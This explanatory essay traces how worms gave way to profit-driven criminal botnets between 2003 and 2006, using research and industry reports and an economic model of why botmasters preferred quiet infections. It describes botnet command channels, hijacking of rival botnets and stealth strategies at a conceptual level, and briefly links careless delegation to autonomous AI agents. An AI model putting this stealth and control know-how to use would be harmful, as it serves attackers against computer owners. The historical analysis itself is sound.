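# The shift from hobbyist worms to profit-driven criminal botnets

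## What worms and botnets are, and the argument about careless users

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without further help from its author. A botnet is a network of infected computers controlled by someone other than their owners. Around 2000, worms were the better-known threat. One person would release a worm, often for notoriety, and it would clog networks around the world within hours or days. Criminals then found more lasting uses for other people's computers. The antivirus company Kaspersky dates this change to 2004 and says that from then on most worms and Trojans (programs that pose as something harmless and do not copy themselves) were used to make money illegally.

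The change is relevant to a question beyond computer crime. If many people have a tool that, like a worm, acts on its own once released, does the danger come from the most careless user or from people who know exactly what they are doing? We can check an answer against more than three decades of worms and botnets.

### From infection to orders

Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, defined a worm as a program that spreads itself across a network by exploiting flaws in widely used services. They defined a virus as a program that infects files that would not otherwise move, so it needs a user to act and tends to spread more slowly. They admitted that the line is not sharp, and their taxonomy includes email worms that do nothing until somebody opens the attachment. A worm's payload is whatever it does apart from spreading.

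A bot is an infected computer controlled by someone other than its owner. The term applies however the computer was infected, for example by a worm or a Trojan. The botmaster is the person or group that controls a botnet, and the command and control is the channel the botmaster uses to send orders and receive reports.

Suppose someone opens an email attachment on an old home computer. The attachment installs a small program that starts whenever the computer does and shows nothing on the screen. The program contacts a server at an address written into its code and reports that a new machine is available. The computer is now a bot. It checks in with the server regularly, but for days it may receive no orders. Then the server sends it an advertisement for cheap pills and ten thousand email addresses. The bot emails the advertisement to those addresses, reports which ones failed, and goes back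 to checking in. The owner notices at most a slow connection. Meanwhile, thousands of other bots have received the same advertisement with different addresses.

Mail systems keep lists of machines that send spam and refuse their messages, so a botmaster who sent all this from one rented server could be blocked. Spreading the work over many relays gets round the lists. Weaver and colleagues noted this of Sobig, a worm whose accompanying Trojan turned victims' computers into mail relays. Their paper appeared in October 2003, so the commercial use of infected computers had begun before the date Kaspersky gives for the general change.

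Someone who releases a worm without command and control can no longer aim it, correct it or switch it off. A botmaster can do all three with a botnet, but depends on servers that other people can find and seize. The U.S. Justice Department described one such seizure in *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). It targeted the domains and servers behind four botnets named Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Their operators had hijacked more than three million devices, mostly equipment such as video recorders, web cameras and home routers, and used them for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site or network with traffic until it stops working.

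### Worms before 2004

The worms of the earlier period spread fast and were hard to miss. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, doubled its infected population every 8.5 seconds in its first minute and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Code Red, in July 2001, had taken about 37 minutes to double. Slammer had no malicious payload, but the traffic from its copies saturated networks and put database servers out of action, which led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines. Weaver and colleagues found that worms with no payload, or one that did not work, were by far the most common. They explained the broken payloads by noting that a worm can still spread with a bug in its payload, whereas a bug in its spreading code usually stops it. Some worms were meant to be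 destructive, such as Klez, an email worm with a timed routine for erasing data.

It is harder to establish who wrote these programs. Weaver and colleagues listed eight motives, from experimental curiosity to cyber warfare. Under "pride and power" they placed attackers who want to show off their knowledge and their ability to hurt others, typically unorganised individuals or small groups who attack whatever they find vulnerable. They placed the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that escaped, under curiosity. The list includes the familiar lone author seeking attention, but it covers attackers that experts considered plausible and doesn't count how many worms belong under each motive. Moore and colleagues had only Slammer's code to go on, and could infer little about its author beyond the mistakes in it.

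### The least-cautious-delegator model

A delegator is a person or organisation that lets software act on its behalf without approving each step. Someone who releases a worm delegates about as completely as anyone can, since the program picks the victims and its author can't call it back. The least-cautious-delegator model (a convenient label, not an established term) is the claim that when many people hold the same autonomous tool, the one who supervises it least determines the danger to everyone. If 999 out of a thousand people watch their copies closely, their vigilance doesn't restrain the remaining copy. As the tool reaches more people, the odds rise that at least one will be very careless.

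The most similar published argument comes from a dispute about artificial intelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety concerns slow the adoption of AI in high-stakes work, pointing to the simple statistical tools that hospitals and courts still use. The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking at the most conservative actors, while the most aggressive ones determine the speed of adoption. A hospital may deliberate for years over a tool for predicting sepsis while its doctors consult a chatbot without asking anybody. This reply is about how quickly a technology spreads, and it takes a further step to claim that the most eager adopters also do the most damage.

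A second part of the argument is about how many people delegate carelessly. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a two-week experimental study that documented ten substantial vulnerabilities in autonomous AI agents, argues that users gradually learned to protect themselves against earlier internet threats, but that few people yet understand what it means to give authority to a program that keeps running. If so, careless delegators are common for now, though the study does not measure how much of the total harm they cause.

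Early worms look like good evidence for the model. Slammer's author used a wrong constant and a wrong machine instruction in the routine that chose which addresses to attack, so any single copy cycled through only part of the internet. The errors hardly mattered, because each copy took its starting point from the number of milliseconds since its host had last started up, and together the copies covered the gaps. The author also included nothing to make the worm slow down or stop. An unknown person's sloppy work thus grounded aircraft on a Saturday morning, and the good conduct of every other programmer did nothing to prevent it.

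The model also depends on many people having the same tool, and by 2003 this was becoming true of worms. The code that scans for victims works the same whatever flaw the worm exploits, so an attacker can reuse an existing worm with a new exploit. Slapper's author did this with the source code of an earlier worm, Scalper. Weaver and colleagues concluded that the delay between the publication of a flaw and the release of a worm that exploits it could shrink almost to zero.

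But the same evidence also raises a problem for the model. Slammer scanned so aggressively that its copies competed with one another for bandwidth and slowed their own spread. The heavy traffic also exposed the worm, and within an hour many sites were filtering it out, which relieved the networks but came too late to save the vulnerable machines. Moore and colleagues suggested that a more sophisticated author might have stopped the scanning after ten minutes and left the program dormant on more than 75,000 computers for later use. Identifying the attack would then probably have taken hours or days, and many of the infected machines might never have been found. Weaver and colleagues similarly wrote that a truly destructive, optimised worm requires patience and meticulousness that few attackers show. In both hypothetical cases, the worm becomes more dangerous because its author takes more care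 over it.

The early worms show that one careless person can hurt a great many strangers. The stronger claim, that the least careful person sets the level of danger, also depends on how harm adds up across users, which a formal version of the model has to specify, and on what "careful" means.

### Motive, organisation and care

Describing the change as one from hobbyists to professionals mixes up three things: the author's motive, which may be fame, money or the purposes of a state; whether the author works alone or in a group; and how carefully the author works. People usually picture a "professional" as paid, part of a group and careful, but these traits don't have to occur together.

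Weaver and colleagues had already recognised that either an individual or an organised group might launch a worm for extortion. More recently, the operators of the four botnets of 2026 sold access to infected devices to other criminals, and some victims received demands for money, so profit was clearly a motive. Yet KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, identified a 22-year-old Canadian as a core operator of Kimwolf and reported, citing people familiar with the investigation, that the other prime suspect was a 15-year-old living in Germany. According to the site, the Canadian suspect faces criminal charges in Canada and the United States, and had earlier launched denial-of-service attacks and other harassment against the site's author. If these accusations are true, the suspect ran a botnet for money and also publicly harassed a journalist who covers botnets.

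"Care" can mean two things here, and using one word for both causes much confusion. Operational care is an author's effort to keep a program working, hidden and under control, while care for others is the effort to limit harm to people who are not the target.

The operators of Aisuru, the oldest of the four botnets, ran it carefully but without care for other people. Dobbins (2025), in *ASERT Threat Summary*, wrote that they sold attacks to a restricted clientele, researched new exploits to infect more devices, and had reportedly taken measures to avoid hitting government, police and military networks. Avoiding the police can easily be read as self-preservation. The restraint towards the military may have been limited, since the Justice Department alleges attacks on Defense Department addresses, though it doesn't say which of the four botnets was responsible. Most of the attacks Dobbins describes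 were related to online gaming, but the outgoing floods from infected devices in people's homes exceeded 1.5 terabits per second and disrupted the broadband companies that carried them, along with bystanders' traffic. In October 2025 KrebsOnSecurity reported that Aisuru had been overhauled to support a "more low-key, lucrative and sustainable business", renting out infected devices so that other criminals could disguise where their traffic came from, which left the devices' owners no better off.

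The opposite combination exists too. An experimenter may wish nobody any harm and still lose control of the experiment, as happened in 1988.

Separating the two meanings of care splits the least-cautious-delegator model into two claims, and one could be true while the other is false. Less care for others plausibly means more harm, almost by definition. Less operational care might increase harm if the program runs out of control, or reduce it if the program crashes, draws attention and stops running. A botmaster who carefully supervises a network for three years may do more damage than a vandal whose worm is gone in a week. The model is about supervision, which is closer to operational care, so evidence is needed to show whether less of it leads to more harm.

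### What each kind of evidence can show

Reports that security firms and researchers published at the time are the best guide to dates and to what the programs did, but they are weaker on scale. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, explains that counts of infected computers mislead because they often come from antivirus products. They probably give too much weight to corporate networks and users in certain countries, while much malicious software sits on machines without up-to-date protection. Smith instead counted new families and major variants, 8,530 of them from 1986 to 2013, because a single specimen is enough to prove that a variant exists. But from 2006 antivirus companies relied more on general rules that catch whole classes of program, so fewer individually named variants entered the lists, regardless of what criminals were doing. A tally of program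 types also doesn't directly show why people wrote them.

Economic theory offers a possible explanation for the change. If an infected computer earns money for as long as it stays in the botnet, whoever controls it has a reason to keep the infection hidden. The theory predicts how a profit-seeking botmaster would behave, but only observation can show whether real ones behaved that way.

Some researchers have observed botnets directly. They run honeypots, which are computers left open to attack in order to record it, and they infiltrate working botnets by joining or taking over part of them to measure them. These methods give the most direct view of the orders that botmasters send. However, researchers can only report on botnets they managed to enter, so their sample may be skewed towards badly defended ones. Records from criminal markets add information about prices and payments, but sellers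 exaggerate and a leaked ledger covers only one business.

Court cases and interviews are the only sources that regularly connect a program to the age, motive and associates of the people behind it. Operational carelessness is one of the surest ways to get caught, so court files will tend to make botmasters as a group look sloppier than they are.

Case studies of the most damaging self-spreading programs test the model most directly, because researchers can compare the harm each program did with the care that went into it. There are few such programs, and the authorship of some is disputed or rests on government attribution. Attacks that used AI agents come closest to full delegation, because the software chooses some of its own steps, but they have by far the shortest record.

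## What security firms and researchers recorded between 2003 and 2006

Documents from the time mostly support Kaspersky's date of 2004 for the turn to crime, but the earliest describe worms with a commercial purpose in 2003 and even 2002.

### Spammers and virus writers in 2003

Sobig, the worm whose Trojan turned victims' computers into mail relays, came in a series of variants. Kaspersky's *Malware Trends in 2004* (2004) called the method a "slow burn" because each variant left behind a network of infected machines that was then used to launch a later outbreak. At the peak of Sobig.F, one email in ten carried the worm. Moore and colleagues had suggested that a more sophisticated author would have kept Slammer's victims for later use, and within months somebody was using Sobig to do much the same thing by email.

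In The Christian Science Monitor's *In cyberspace, a dark alliance*, Brian Czarny of the email security firm MessageLabs recalled first noticing spammers and virus writers working together in the spring of 2003. Czarny was the firm's vice president of marketing, spoke more than a year later and gave no figures, so his recollection is weak evidence by itself, but it fits what Kaspersky reported about Sobig.

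Attackers also reused infected computers by scanning the internet for back doors, hidden entrances that other people's programs had left and that let someone return to a machine. The antivirus company Symantec recorded a rise in this scanning during 2003. Its *Internet Security Threat Report* (2004) covers the second half of that year, when scans for an old Trojan called Kuang2 reached 59% of Symantec's sensors, on a port that had seen almost no such traffic before 2003. Attackers who found a machine with a similar Trojan, SubSeven, installed their own back door and added the machine to a network under their control. Relatively few attackers were doing this. Over the same six months, worms made up 43% of the attack activity Symantec saw, down from 78% a year earlier, even though three large worms (Blaster, Welchia and Sobig.F) had broken out within twelve days in August.

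In *Throwback Thursday*, a reprint of a February 2004 article from the trade magazine *Virus Bulletin*, Taylor (2004) asked who was writing these programs. Taylor, who dealt with outbreaks at the antivirus firm Sophos, thought Bugbear, in September 2002, was probably the first worm to alarm the mainstream press about stolen credit card details. Mimail.I appeared in November 2003 and displayed a fake PayPal window to collect the victim's card number and security code. The next day's variant opened a convincing web page instead, and also collected the victim's mother's maiden name, a common security question at banks.

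That Christmas somebody sent a vast number of emails in the names of several banks, urging customers to install protective software. The Bank of England, whose address appeared on some of them, received more than 100,000 replies, mostly automatic out-of-office messages. Taylor judged this to be a well-organised attempt at fraud. It may have been, but the organisers had not checked the attachment, which had been cut short and contained no code.

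Taylor saw a "definite hint" of criminal involvement but left open whether criminals had moved into virus writing or existing virus writers had started to make money, writing that it was "far too early to draw any conclusions". *Throwback Thursday* (Martin, 2015), a look back through the magazine's archive, called this almost the exact point at which the antivirus community realised what was happening, although Taylor's first example was already 17 months old by then.

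### The outbreaks of 2004

Just after New Year 2004, thousands of users of the chat service ICQ received a link to a website. The site used a flaw in Internet Explorer to install Mitglieder, a Trojan that relayed spam. Bagle, an email worm, followed. Kaspersky believed the same programmers had written both, and reported that they released Bagle from computers already infected with Mitglieder. MyDoom then surpassed Sobig as the largest epidemic Kaspersky had seen. MyDoom left a back door on infected computers, and Symantec reported that two more worms, Doomjuice and Deadhat, soon spread through it.

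InternetNews' *Cyber Criminals Prove Elusive* reported that the Finnish security firm F-Secure had sorted the year's six major outbreaks by purpose. Three were for specific crimes. MyDoom and Bagle created relays for spam, and Korgo collected credit card and banking details. The other three outbreaks were Netsky, Sasser and Sober.

The even split is weak evidence of a year in transition, because the six outbreaks may not have had six independent authors. F-Secure suspected that one group had written both MyDoom and Bagle, because both used Mitglieder, and a single German author admitted to Sasser and some versions of Netsky. The sorting also relies on what each program did, and Netsky is hard to classify. It removed Bagle, MyDoom and Mimail from the computers it infected, while its authors and Bagle's traded insults inside their code and, at the height of the feud, released several new variants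 of both worms a day. InternetNews noted that Netsky also had a payload of its own that compromised the machine, so it is hard to tell whether its authors opposed spammers or were rival spammers themselves.

Kaspersky named MyDoom and Sasser as the most damaging programs of 2004. F-Secure's list classed only one of the two as profit-driven, so profit-seekers were not behind all of that year's worst outbreaks. Kaspersky's review also described a business that had little to do with outbreaks. Botmasters leased their networks to spammers, or launched a short "demonstration" attack on a website and demanded money to refrain from a full one. Kaspersky traced the origins of these developments to 2003.

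### Symantec's count of infected computers

In a September 2004 press release, Symantec said the average number of bots it monitored each day had risen from under 2,000 to more than 30,000 in the first six months of the year, the most quoted figure of the period. It recorded a peak of 75,000 on one day.

News outlets reported these figures differently. The Christian Science Monitor described a rise in bot *networks*, dated the lower figure to the first half of 2003, and added that each network could contain thousands of computers, which would imply tens of millions of infected machines. InformationWeek's *More Security Attacks Motivated By Greed, Symantec Reports* also gave 30,000 networks, but with a peak of 75,000 infected computers, which would mean an average of two or three computers per network. MIT Technology Review's *When Bot Nets Attack* (2004) described the figures as counts of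 machines newly recruited each day.

The confusion between bot networks and infected computers may have started at Symantec. Dean Turner, executive editor of the company's threat report, spoke of a rise in "bot networks" in Enterprise Systems Journal's *Patch or Perish* (2004), but specified twice that the count was "by unique IPs", meaning internet addresses, which belong to individual machines or connections. Symantec's *Internet Security Threat Report* (2005) shows that the company counted infected computers. It gives the count as "unique bots identified per day" and charts the number of active computers from 1 January 2004. The fifteenfold rise took place within half a year.

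According to the 2005 report, the count fell from over 30,000 a day in late July 2004 to under 5,000 by the end of December, then recovered to an average of 10,352 in the first half of 2005. Symantec credited much of the fall to Service Pack 2, a large security update for Windows XP released in August 2004. CRN's *Symantec* reported that the update came with a firewall that by default closed or restricted two of the network ports through which bots spread. In Route Fifty's *Finally, some headway in the battle for Internet security?* (2005), Alfred Huger, a director at Symantec, also attributed the fall to better-informed users and to internet providers finding botnets and shutting them down.

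A falling count could mean that there were fewer bots or that bots were scanning less. Symantec identified bots from network traffic, by the way they scanned for new victims, and flagged an address only if its traffic matched a known pattern of coordinated scanning and nothing else. A bot that sent spam all day without scanning would not be counted. The company acknowledged that its method would miss some bots and could mistake other malicious programs for them.

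Other series in Symantec's reports moved more steadily:

| Symantec's figures | Jan–June 2004 | July–Dec 2004 | Jan–June 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots identified per day | under 2,000, rising to over 30,000 | over 30,000, falling to under 5,000 | 10,352 on average |
| New Windows viruses and worms | 4,496 | 7,360 | 10,866 |
| Share of top 50 malicious programs that could relay email | 37% | 53% | 64% |
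| Share of top 50 that exposed confidential information | 44% | 54% | 74% |

The last of these shares reached 80% in the second half of 2005, according to Symantec (2006). The two shares come closest to measuring purpose, since relaying email and collecting passwords are useful mainly to people who want money. But they measure only what a program could do. Symantec attributed most of the rise in exposed information to the spread of bots, which typically come with many functions that the botmaster may not use.

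The growth in new viruses and worms is more misleading, because almost all of it came from people modifying existing programs. Symantec counted 994 new viruses and worms in the first half of 2003, and the number grew elevenfold in two years, while the number of distinct families stayed between 141 and 184 per half-year. The source code of three common bots, Spybot, Gaobot and Randex, was public. Kevin Hogan of Symantec said in The Register's *The strange death of the mass mailing virus* that "thousands worldwide" had modified and reposted Gaobot's code. So by the end of 2004, bots fit the least-cautious-delegator model's premise that many people have the same tool.

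Symantec inferred that the number of botmasters was growing, reasoning that one botmaster was unlikely to use more than one variant. Evidence in the same report casts doubt on this inference, since one author can produce many variants. In June 2005, Symantec received 97 variants of a single worm, Mytob, in such quick succession that it suspected an attempt to outrun antivirus updates.

### Honeypots and chat channels

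For *Know Your Enemy: Tracking Botnets* (2005), the Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, let attackers compromise honeypots and then watched the chat channels the attackers used to give orders. Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University developed this idea into a systematic method in *A Multifaceted Approach to Understanding the Botnet Phenomenon* (2006).

Most botnets of the time used Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a system for large text-based chat rooms. Rajab and colleagues described how botmasters used it to control infected computers. A newly infected computer looked up the name of a chat server and connected. The botmaster used a name instead of a fixed numerical address so that the server could move if someone blocked it. The bot gave a password for the server and usually another for the channel, both stored in its own code. It then read the channel's topic,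 the line that tells human visitors what a room is about, and carried it out as an order, so it could start work even when the botmaster was away. To give any other order, the botmaster first had to log in to the bots with a further password, meant to stop rivals from taking them over.

That protection was imperfect. Hogan told The Register that anyone who knew a botnet's channel and Gaobot's commands could order the machines to install a different version of the bot and report to a new channel. Stealing a botnet this way, he said, spared the thief the work of building one.

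To capture bots, Rajab and colleagues watched unused blocks of internet addresses, where almost any incoming connection is suspect. Some addresses led to software that imitated vulnerable Windows services just well enough for an attacker to reveal where the bot program could be downloaded. Others led to honeypots running real, unpatched copies of Windows XP. A gateway stopped these honeypots from attacking anyone or infecting one another, but let them contact their chat servers.

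The researchers then ran each captured program on an isolated network, where a server posed as the botmaster's. They recorded the passwords, nickname and channel the bot used, and tried a long list of commands to learn which ones it accepted and how it replied. If they lacked the botmaster's password, they put the commands in the channel topic, because the bot ran commands found there without requiring one. By copying the bot's replies, their tracking program could join the real channel and pass for a bot.

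The 2006 paper "A Multifaceted Approach to Understanding the Botnet Phenomenon" describes 192 botnets tracked over a little more than three months, each with between a few hundred and several thousand members. Bots trying to spread accounted for 27% of the malicious connection attempts at unused internet addresses the researchers monitored. The researchers also checked 800,000 internet domains for signs that a computer there had recently looked up the name of a known botnet server, and found evidence of infection in 11%.

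The Honeynet Project tracked fewer botnets, though at least one of them was far larger. Netcraft's *Honeynet*, a news report on the project's paper, reports more than 100 botnets and 226,585 unique addresses joining their channels over three months. The address count is an imperfect measure of the number of computers, because many home connections change addresses from time to time. Extrapolating from the portion it could see, the project estimated that attackers controlled more than a million computers. One of the botnets had 50,000 members, about ten times the number of bots that Symantec was identifying worldwide on a typical day in December 2004, during the same winter. The fall in Symantec's count didn't mean that botnets were disappearing.

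Neither group of researchers could see botmasters' motives clearly. Rajab and colleagues wrote that earlier malicious programs had mostly served to show off skill while botnets served crime, but this was background, not something they measured. The Honeynet Project saw a mixture of motives. Computer Crime Research Center reported that the project observed 226 denial-of-service attacks on 99 targets between November and January. In passages excerpted by Granneman (2006), the project's researchers mentioned attacks on business competitors but also joked that script kiddies, meaning amateurs who run other people's tools, considered such attacks "an appropriate solution to every social problem". They thought some botmasters were highly skilled and perhaps part of organised crime, and warned in iTnews' *Botnets used as tool for range of attacks* that a botnet was a powerful weapon "even in unskilled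 hands".

### What observers concluded in 2005

By 2005, reports were linking attacks to profit with little hedging. Taylor had asked whether criminals were involved, and in September 2004 Symantec had said only that a rise in attacks on online shops might indicate a move from notoriety to profit. A year later Symantec stated that many current threats were motivated by profit, and it had better evidence. In July 2005 its analysts monitored a chat in which a self-proclaimed botnet owner advertised the network's size, capacity and price. Custom bot programs were for sale at $200 to $300. Another program, Gpcoder, encrypted victims' documents and left instructions for buying the decoder, reportedly for $200.

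Marcus Sachs, who had no antivirus software to sell, was volunteer director of the Internet Storm Center, a monitoring project with about 40 volunteers. He said in an interview for *Todays Hackers Code for Cash, Not Chaos* (Naraine, 2005) that the shift towards stealing financial details had taken place over the previous 18 to 24 months, which puts its start between July 2003 and January 2004. There had been no big worm since Sasser, more than a year before. Sachs thought big worms had peaked, though a newcomer might still want to make a name with a nuisance worm.

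The antivirus firm Panda made the strongest claim. In its review of 2005, reported in iTnews' *Organized cyber criminals dominate malware creation*, Panda said the days of virus writers seeking notoriety were long gone. Its laboratory director, Luis Corrons, said that criminals now wanted "silent infections" that would keep them out of the news. Panda's main statistic, more than 10,000 new bot variants in 2005, has the same weakness as Symantec's count of variants.

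In December 2005 the security expert Bruce Schneier drew a similar contrast in *The Hackers are Coming!*, writing that criminals had become the main perpetrators of internet attacks. He cited data from more than 500 networks monitored by his company, Counterpane, where noisy scanning was declining and stealthier, targeted scanning was increasing. Half of the targeted scans were aimed at financial firms. These data are stronger evidence of a change in methods than of who was responsible. The case for organised crime rested partly on the many probes of banks from Romanian addresses, but Symantec cautioned that attackers often work through other people's computers, so an address doesn't reveal where they are.

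Schneier also compared the two kinds of attacker, and his description of the criminals only partly fits the word "professional". He wrote that they were stealthier than hobbyists but cared less about finesse, used whatever worked and were more willing to risk prison.

### Whether 2004 was a break

Most of these observers sold security products or services. An eWeek columnist praised Symantec's report as well researched but noted that the company had a vested interest in making the situation look as bleak as possible. That interest is a good reason to distrust dramatic adjectives and round totals. It gives less reason to doubt the direction of the change, since Symantec also reported that its own bot count had collapsed and that large companies had felt no notable impact from the increase in denial-of-service attacks.

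The bigger problem is that these methods were better at detecting noisy infections than quiet ones. Symantec's bot count and the monitoring of unused addresses at Johns Hopkins both relied on programs that scan, and antivirus statistics rely on somebody noticing an infection. If infections were becoming quieter, all of these methods would increasingly undercount them. The undercount would hide part of the growth in criminal use, so it can't explain the apparent shift. But it makes the fall in noisy attacks a poor guide to the total number of infected computers, and it means there is no trustworthy figure for the share of attacks that criminals carried out.

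What the programs did and what people offered for sale are the evidence that depends least on counting. Mimail's request for a card's security code, for example, reveals its purpose without any data from sensor networks. Such evidence first appears in 2002, becomes common in 2003 and keeps growing through 2005, so 2004 falls in the middle of a gradual rise in criminal use. Big network worms seem to have declined more suddenly. Sachs could name none after Sasser in May 2004. Schneier mentioned a new one, Zotob, before the end of 2005, but the run of global outbreaks had stopped.

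Old worms stayed active after such worms had gone out of fashion. In the second half of 2005, almost three years after Slammer's release, the exploit it used was still the most common attack on Symantec's sensors, at 45% of the total (*Internet Security Threat Report*, 2006).

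## Economic theory of why profit favours quiet software

By 2005 several observers had noticed that criminals preferred quiet infections. A little arithmetic shows why they would, and in which circumstances they wouldn't.

### A model of a botmaster's profit

Suppose a botmaster infects a batch of computers and earns money from them until somebody cleans them. The profit is then

π = N × y × T − C − P

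where:

- π is the profit over the life of the botnet
- N is the number of bots
- y is the average income per bot per day
- T is the average number of days until removal
- C is the cost of writing or buying the program, spreading it and running the servers
- P is the expected punishment, meaning the chance of getting caught multiplied by what the penalty would cost the botmaster

Multiplying N by T gives machine-days, which are what a botmaster has to sell. Noise is anything that helps other people notice an infection. Faster scanning, for example, finds more victims, so N rises, but it also alerts network operators and antivirus companies, so T falls. If everything else stays the same, extra noise raises profit only while N grows by a larger factor than T shrinks. A botmaster who doubles the number of infections but keeps each one for a third of the time ends up with two-thirds of the machine-days.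 Noise probably raises P too, since outbreaks that make the news attract investigators. A profit seeker should therefore spread more slowly and make somewhat less noise than would maximise machine-days.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A loud worm holds 1,000,000 computers for 2 days, or 2 million machine-days. A quiet bot program holds 50,000 computers for 100 days, or 5 million machine-days. If every machine-day earns the same, the quiet program earns two and a half times as much from a twentieth of the computers. If owners cleaned the quiet infections after 40 days, the two would earn the same, and if they cleaned them sooner, the loud worm would earn more.

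The assumption of equal income suits spam better than denial-of-service attacks. The loud worm's author has two days to find customers for a million machines, and many of those machines would probably sit idle. But in a denial-of-service attack, the number of machines attacking at the same moment matters most, so a large, short-lived botnet may be worth more than an estimate based on machine-days.

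Whether noisy uses of a botnet earn less in practice is unsettled. *Business Model of a Botnet* (Putman, Abhishta and Nieuwenhuis, 2018) cites a claim that spam and denial-of-service attacks are the least profitable uses because they are too noisy, but points out that published income estimates for one spam operation and one attack-for-hire service contradict it.

### How blacklists made home computers valuable

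The model takes y, the income from an ordinary home computer, as given. In 2003 much of that income came from spam, in large part because of blacklists.

Around 1997 the company Cyber Promotions became the first to send spam on a massive scale, according to Spamhaus' *The return of the open relays* (2013). It used its own mail servers until other networks blocked them, and then sent its advertisements through other companies' servers. Most mail servers at the time were open relays, which pass on messages from anyone to anyone. Anti-spam groups responded by publishing blacklists of relays that spammers had used, and other mail servers refused messages from the listed relays.

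A blocklisted company's legitimate mail bounced too, so its administrators soon found out and closed the relay. Developers also began shipping mail software with relaying switched off. The number of open relays levelled off at 200,000 to 250,000 in 2002 and then declined. During 2003 spammers moved to open proxies, which forward other people's internet traffic, and then to infected computers.

Spamhaus publishes blacklists, so it has an interest in crediting them. Ramachandran and Feamster (2006), at Georgia Tech, also wrote in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* that blacklists appeared to have all but ended spam through open relays, but they did not measure the effect. The timing does fit, since open relays declined just before Sobig and the other spam-relaying worms of 2003.

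Home computers made good replacements because there were millions of them and most of their addresses had no history of sending spam. Cable companies were signing up households for broadband, and Marcus Sachs of the Internet Storm Center described the result to Naraine as a large pipe with a lightly defended computer at the end. A home computer's owner was also less likely than a company's mail administrator to notice that the address had been blacklisted, because home users usually send their own mail through their provider's servers.

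In a 2003 post to a mailing list for network operators, Steve Linford, the head of Spamhaus, wrote that there was so much money in spam that "crackers and script kiddies have joined" the spammers. He predicted that mass spamming would come to rely on ever more powerful viruses. That November, Linford told the Taipei Times (2003) that the two groups had come together in the previous six months. The newspaper reported that spammers controlled thousands of computers, mostly belonging to home users with fast connections.

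Blacklists also changed what T means for a spammer. A blacklisted bot still runs, but much of its spam no longer arrives, so its useful life ends when it is listed, which may be long before anyone cleans the computer. Ramachandran, Feamster and Dagon (2006), in *Revealing Botnet Membership Using DNSBL Counter-Intelligence*, wrote that botmasters were known to sell "clean" bots, not on any blacklist, at a premium. The researchers reasoned that botmasters must therefore be checking the blacklists themselves, and searched for signs of this in 45 days of queries made to a copy of a large blacklist in November and December 2005.

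An ordinary mail server looks up the computers that send it mail, and other servers look it up in turn. The researchers divided the number of addresses a machine looked up by the number of machines that looked it up. A very high ratio suggested that the machine was checking addresses for some purpose other than receiving mail. The busiest machines were bots infected with Bobax, a worm that relays spam, rather than the dedicated computers the researchers had expected botmasters to use for this. One of the bots had looked up 36,875 addresses.

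This suggests stock-checking but does not prove it. Only 12 of those 36,875 addresses had also sent spam to the researchers' trap, which caught a tiny part of the world's spam. The researchers had built their data set outwards from queries involving known Bobax machines, which made them more likely to find Bobax machines doing the checking.

Ramachandran and Feamster collected more than 10 million spam messages between August 2004 and January 2006 at a domain with no real users. About 85% of the sending addresses sent the domain fewer than ten messages each, a pattern that gives each recipient little to report. Yet about 80% of the spam came from addresses that were already on at least one of eight blacklists when it arrived. Spammers kept using listed machines, presumably because many recipients didn't check every list, but a steady supply of unlisted ones was clearly worth paying for.

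An old bot could still be useful for noisy attacks. Linford said in a September 2004 press quotation, which Dagon, Ramachandran and Feamster reproduce in slides on their research, that botmasters sent spam until their botnets were blacklisted and then sold them for denial-of-service attacks. The model predicts this, because a botmaster has little to lose from noise once the quiet income has gone.

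Noise could also protect the business. Since June 2003, the Taipei Times reported, tens of thousands of infected machines had been flooding Spamhaus itself.

### How a market let people specialise

A worm's author who wanted to make money from spam in the 1990s would also have had to run a business. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang et al., 2015) lists what a spammer of that period had to do: acquire mailing lists, send the email, build a shop, register domains, stock products, take payments and deal with customers. The paper attributes the later change to the ease of taking over computers in large numbers and to the growth of online commerce, which gave each of those computers a value that criminals could turn into cash.

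A market then allowed people to specialise in what they were good at. In the affiliate programmes that came to dominate spam, one business runs the shop, the payments and the deliveries, while independent affiliates bring in customers for a commission of 30–50% of each sale. The affiliate has no money tied up in goods and can switch programmes if one collapses. The programme pays affiliates only for sales, so it can afford to take on hundreds of them.

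Thomas and colleagues use the example of a spammer advertising replica handbags on Twitter to show how far the division of labour can go. The spammer buys fake accounts from people who register them in bulk. Those sellers pay others to solve the puzzles meant to keep out automated programs, to supply foreign phone numbers for text-message checks, and to provide internet addresses that aren't on blacklists. When a customer clicks on the advertisement, an affiliate programme takes over. *The Economics of Online Crime* (Moore, Clayton and Anderson, 2009) compares this specialisation to Adam Smith's pin factory, and dates the rise of online crime as a serious industry to about 2004.

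A market for infected computers rewards a worm's author for waiting. Fifty thousand infected computers are worth little to a programmer who has nothing to advertise, but they are worth keeping if somebody will rent them next month. Schechter and Smith (2003) described a worm designed for such a market before that market was well established. The worm would leave a back door on each victim's computer that opened only to a ticket made for that computer. The worm's author could sell the tickets without ever contacting the infected computers, which would reduce the risk of getting caught. In the model, selling access raises y and lowers P.

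Renting also creates a conflict of interest between the botmaster and the customer. A customer who hires a botnet for a day loses nothing if the infected machines' owners clean them the next day, and so has less reason than the botmaster to avoid attracting attention. The botmaster therefore has a financial reason to restrain customers, and can do so by charging more for conspicuous jobs or turning some customers away. The Aisuru operators' restricted clientele would fit this reasoning, though they may have had other motives.

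Thomas and colleagues caution that it is still unclear how widely criminals buy such services. Researchers mostly see what people offer for sale on forums, where criminals who do everything themselves or deal only with people they know rarely appear.

### Other reasons the big worms stopped

The profit model can explain why criminals chose quiet programs, but not, by itself, why the run of global outbreaks ended after Sasser in May 2004. Someone who writes worms for fame loses no income when the infections disappear. At least four other factors could explain why the outbreaks ended.

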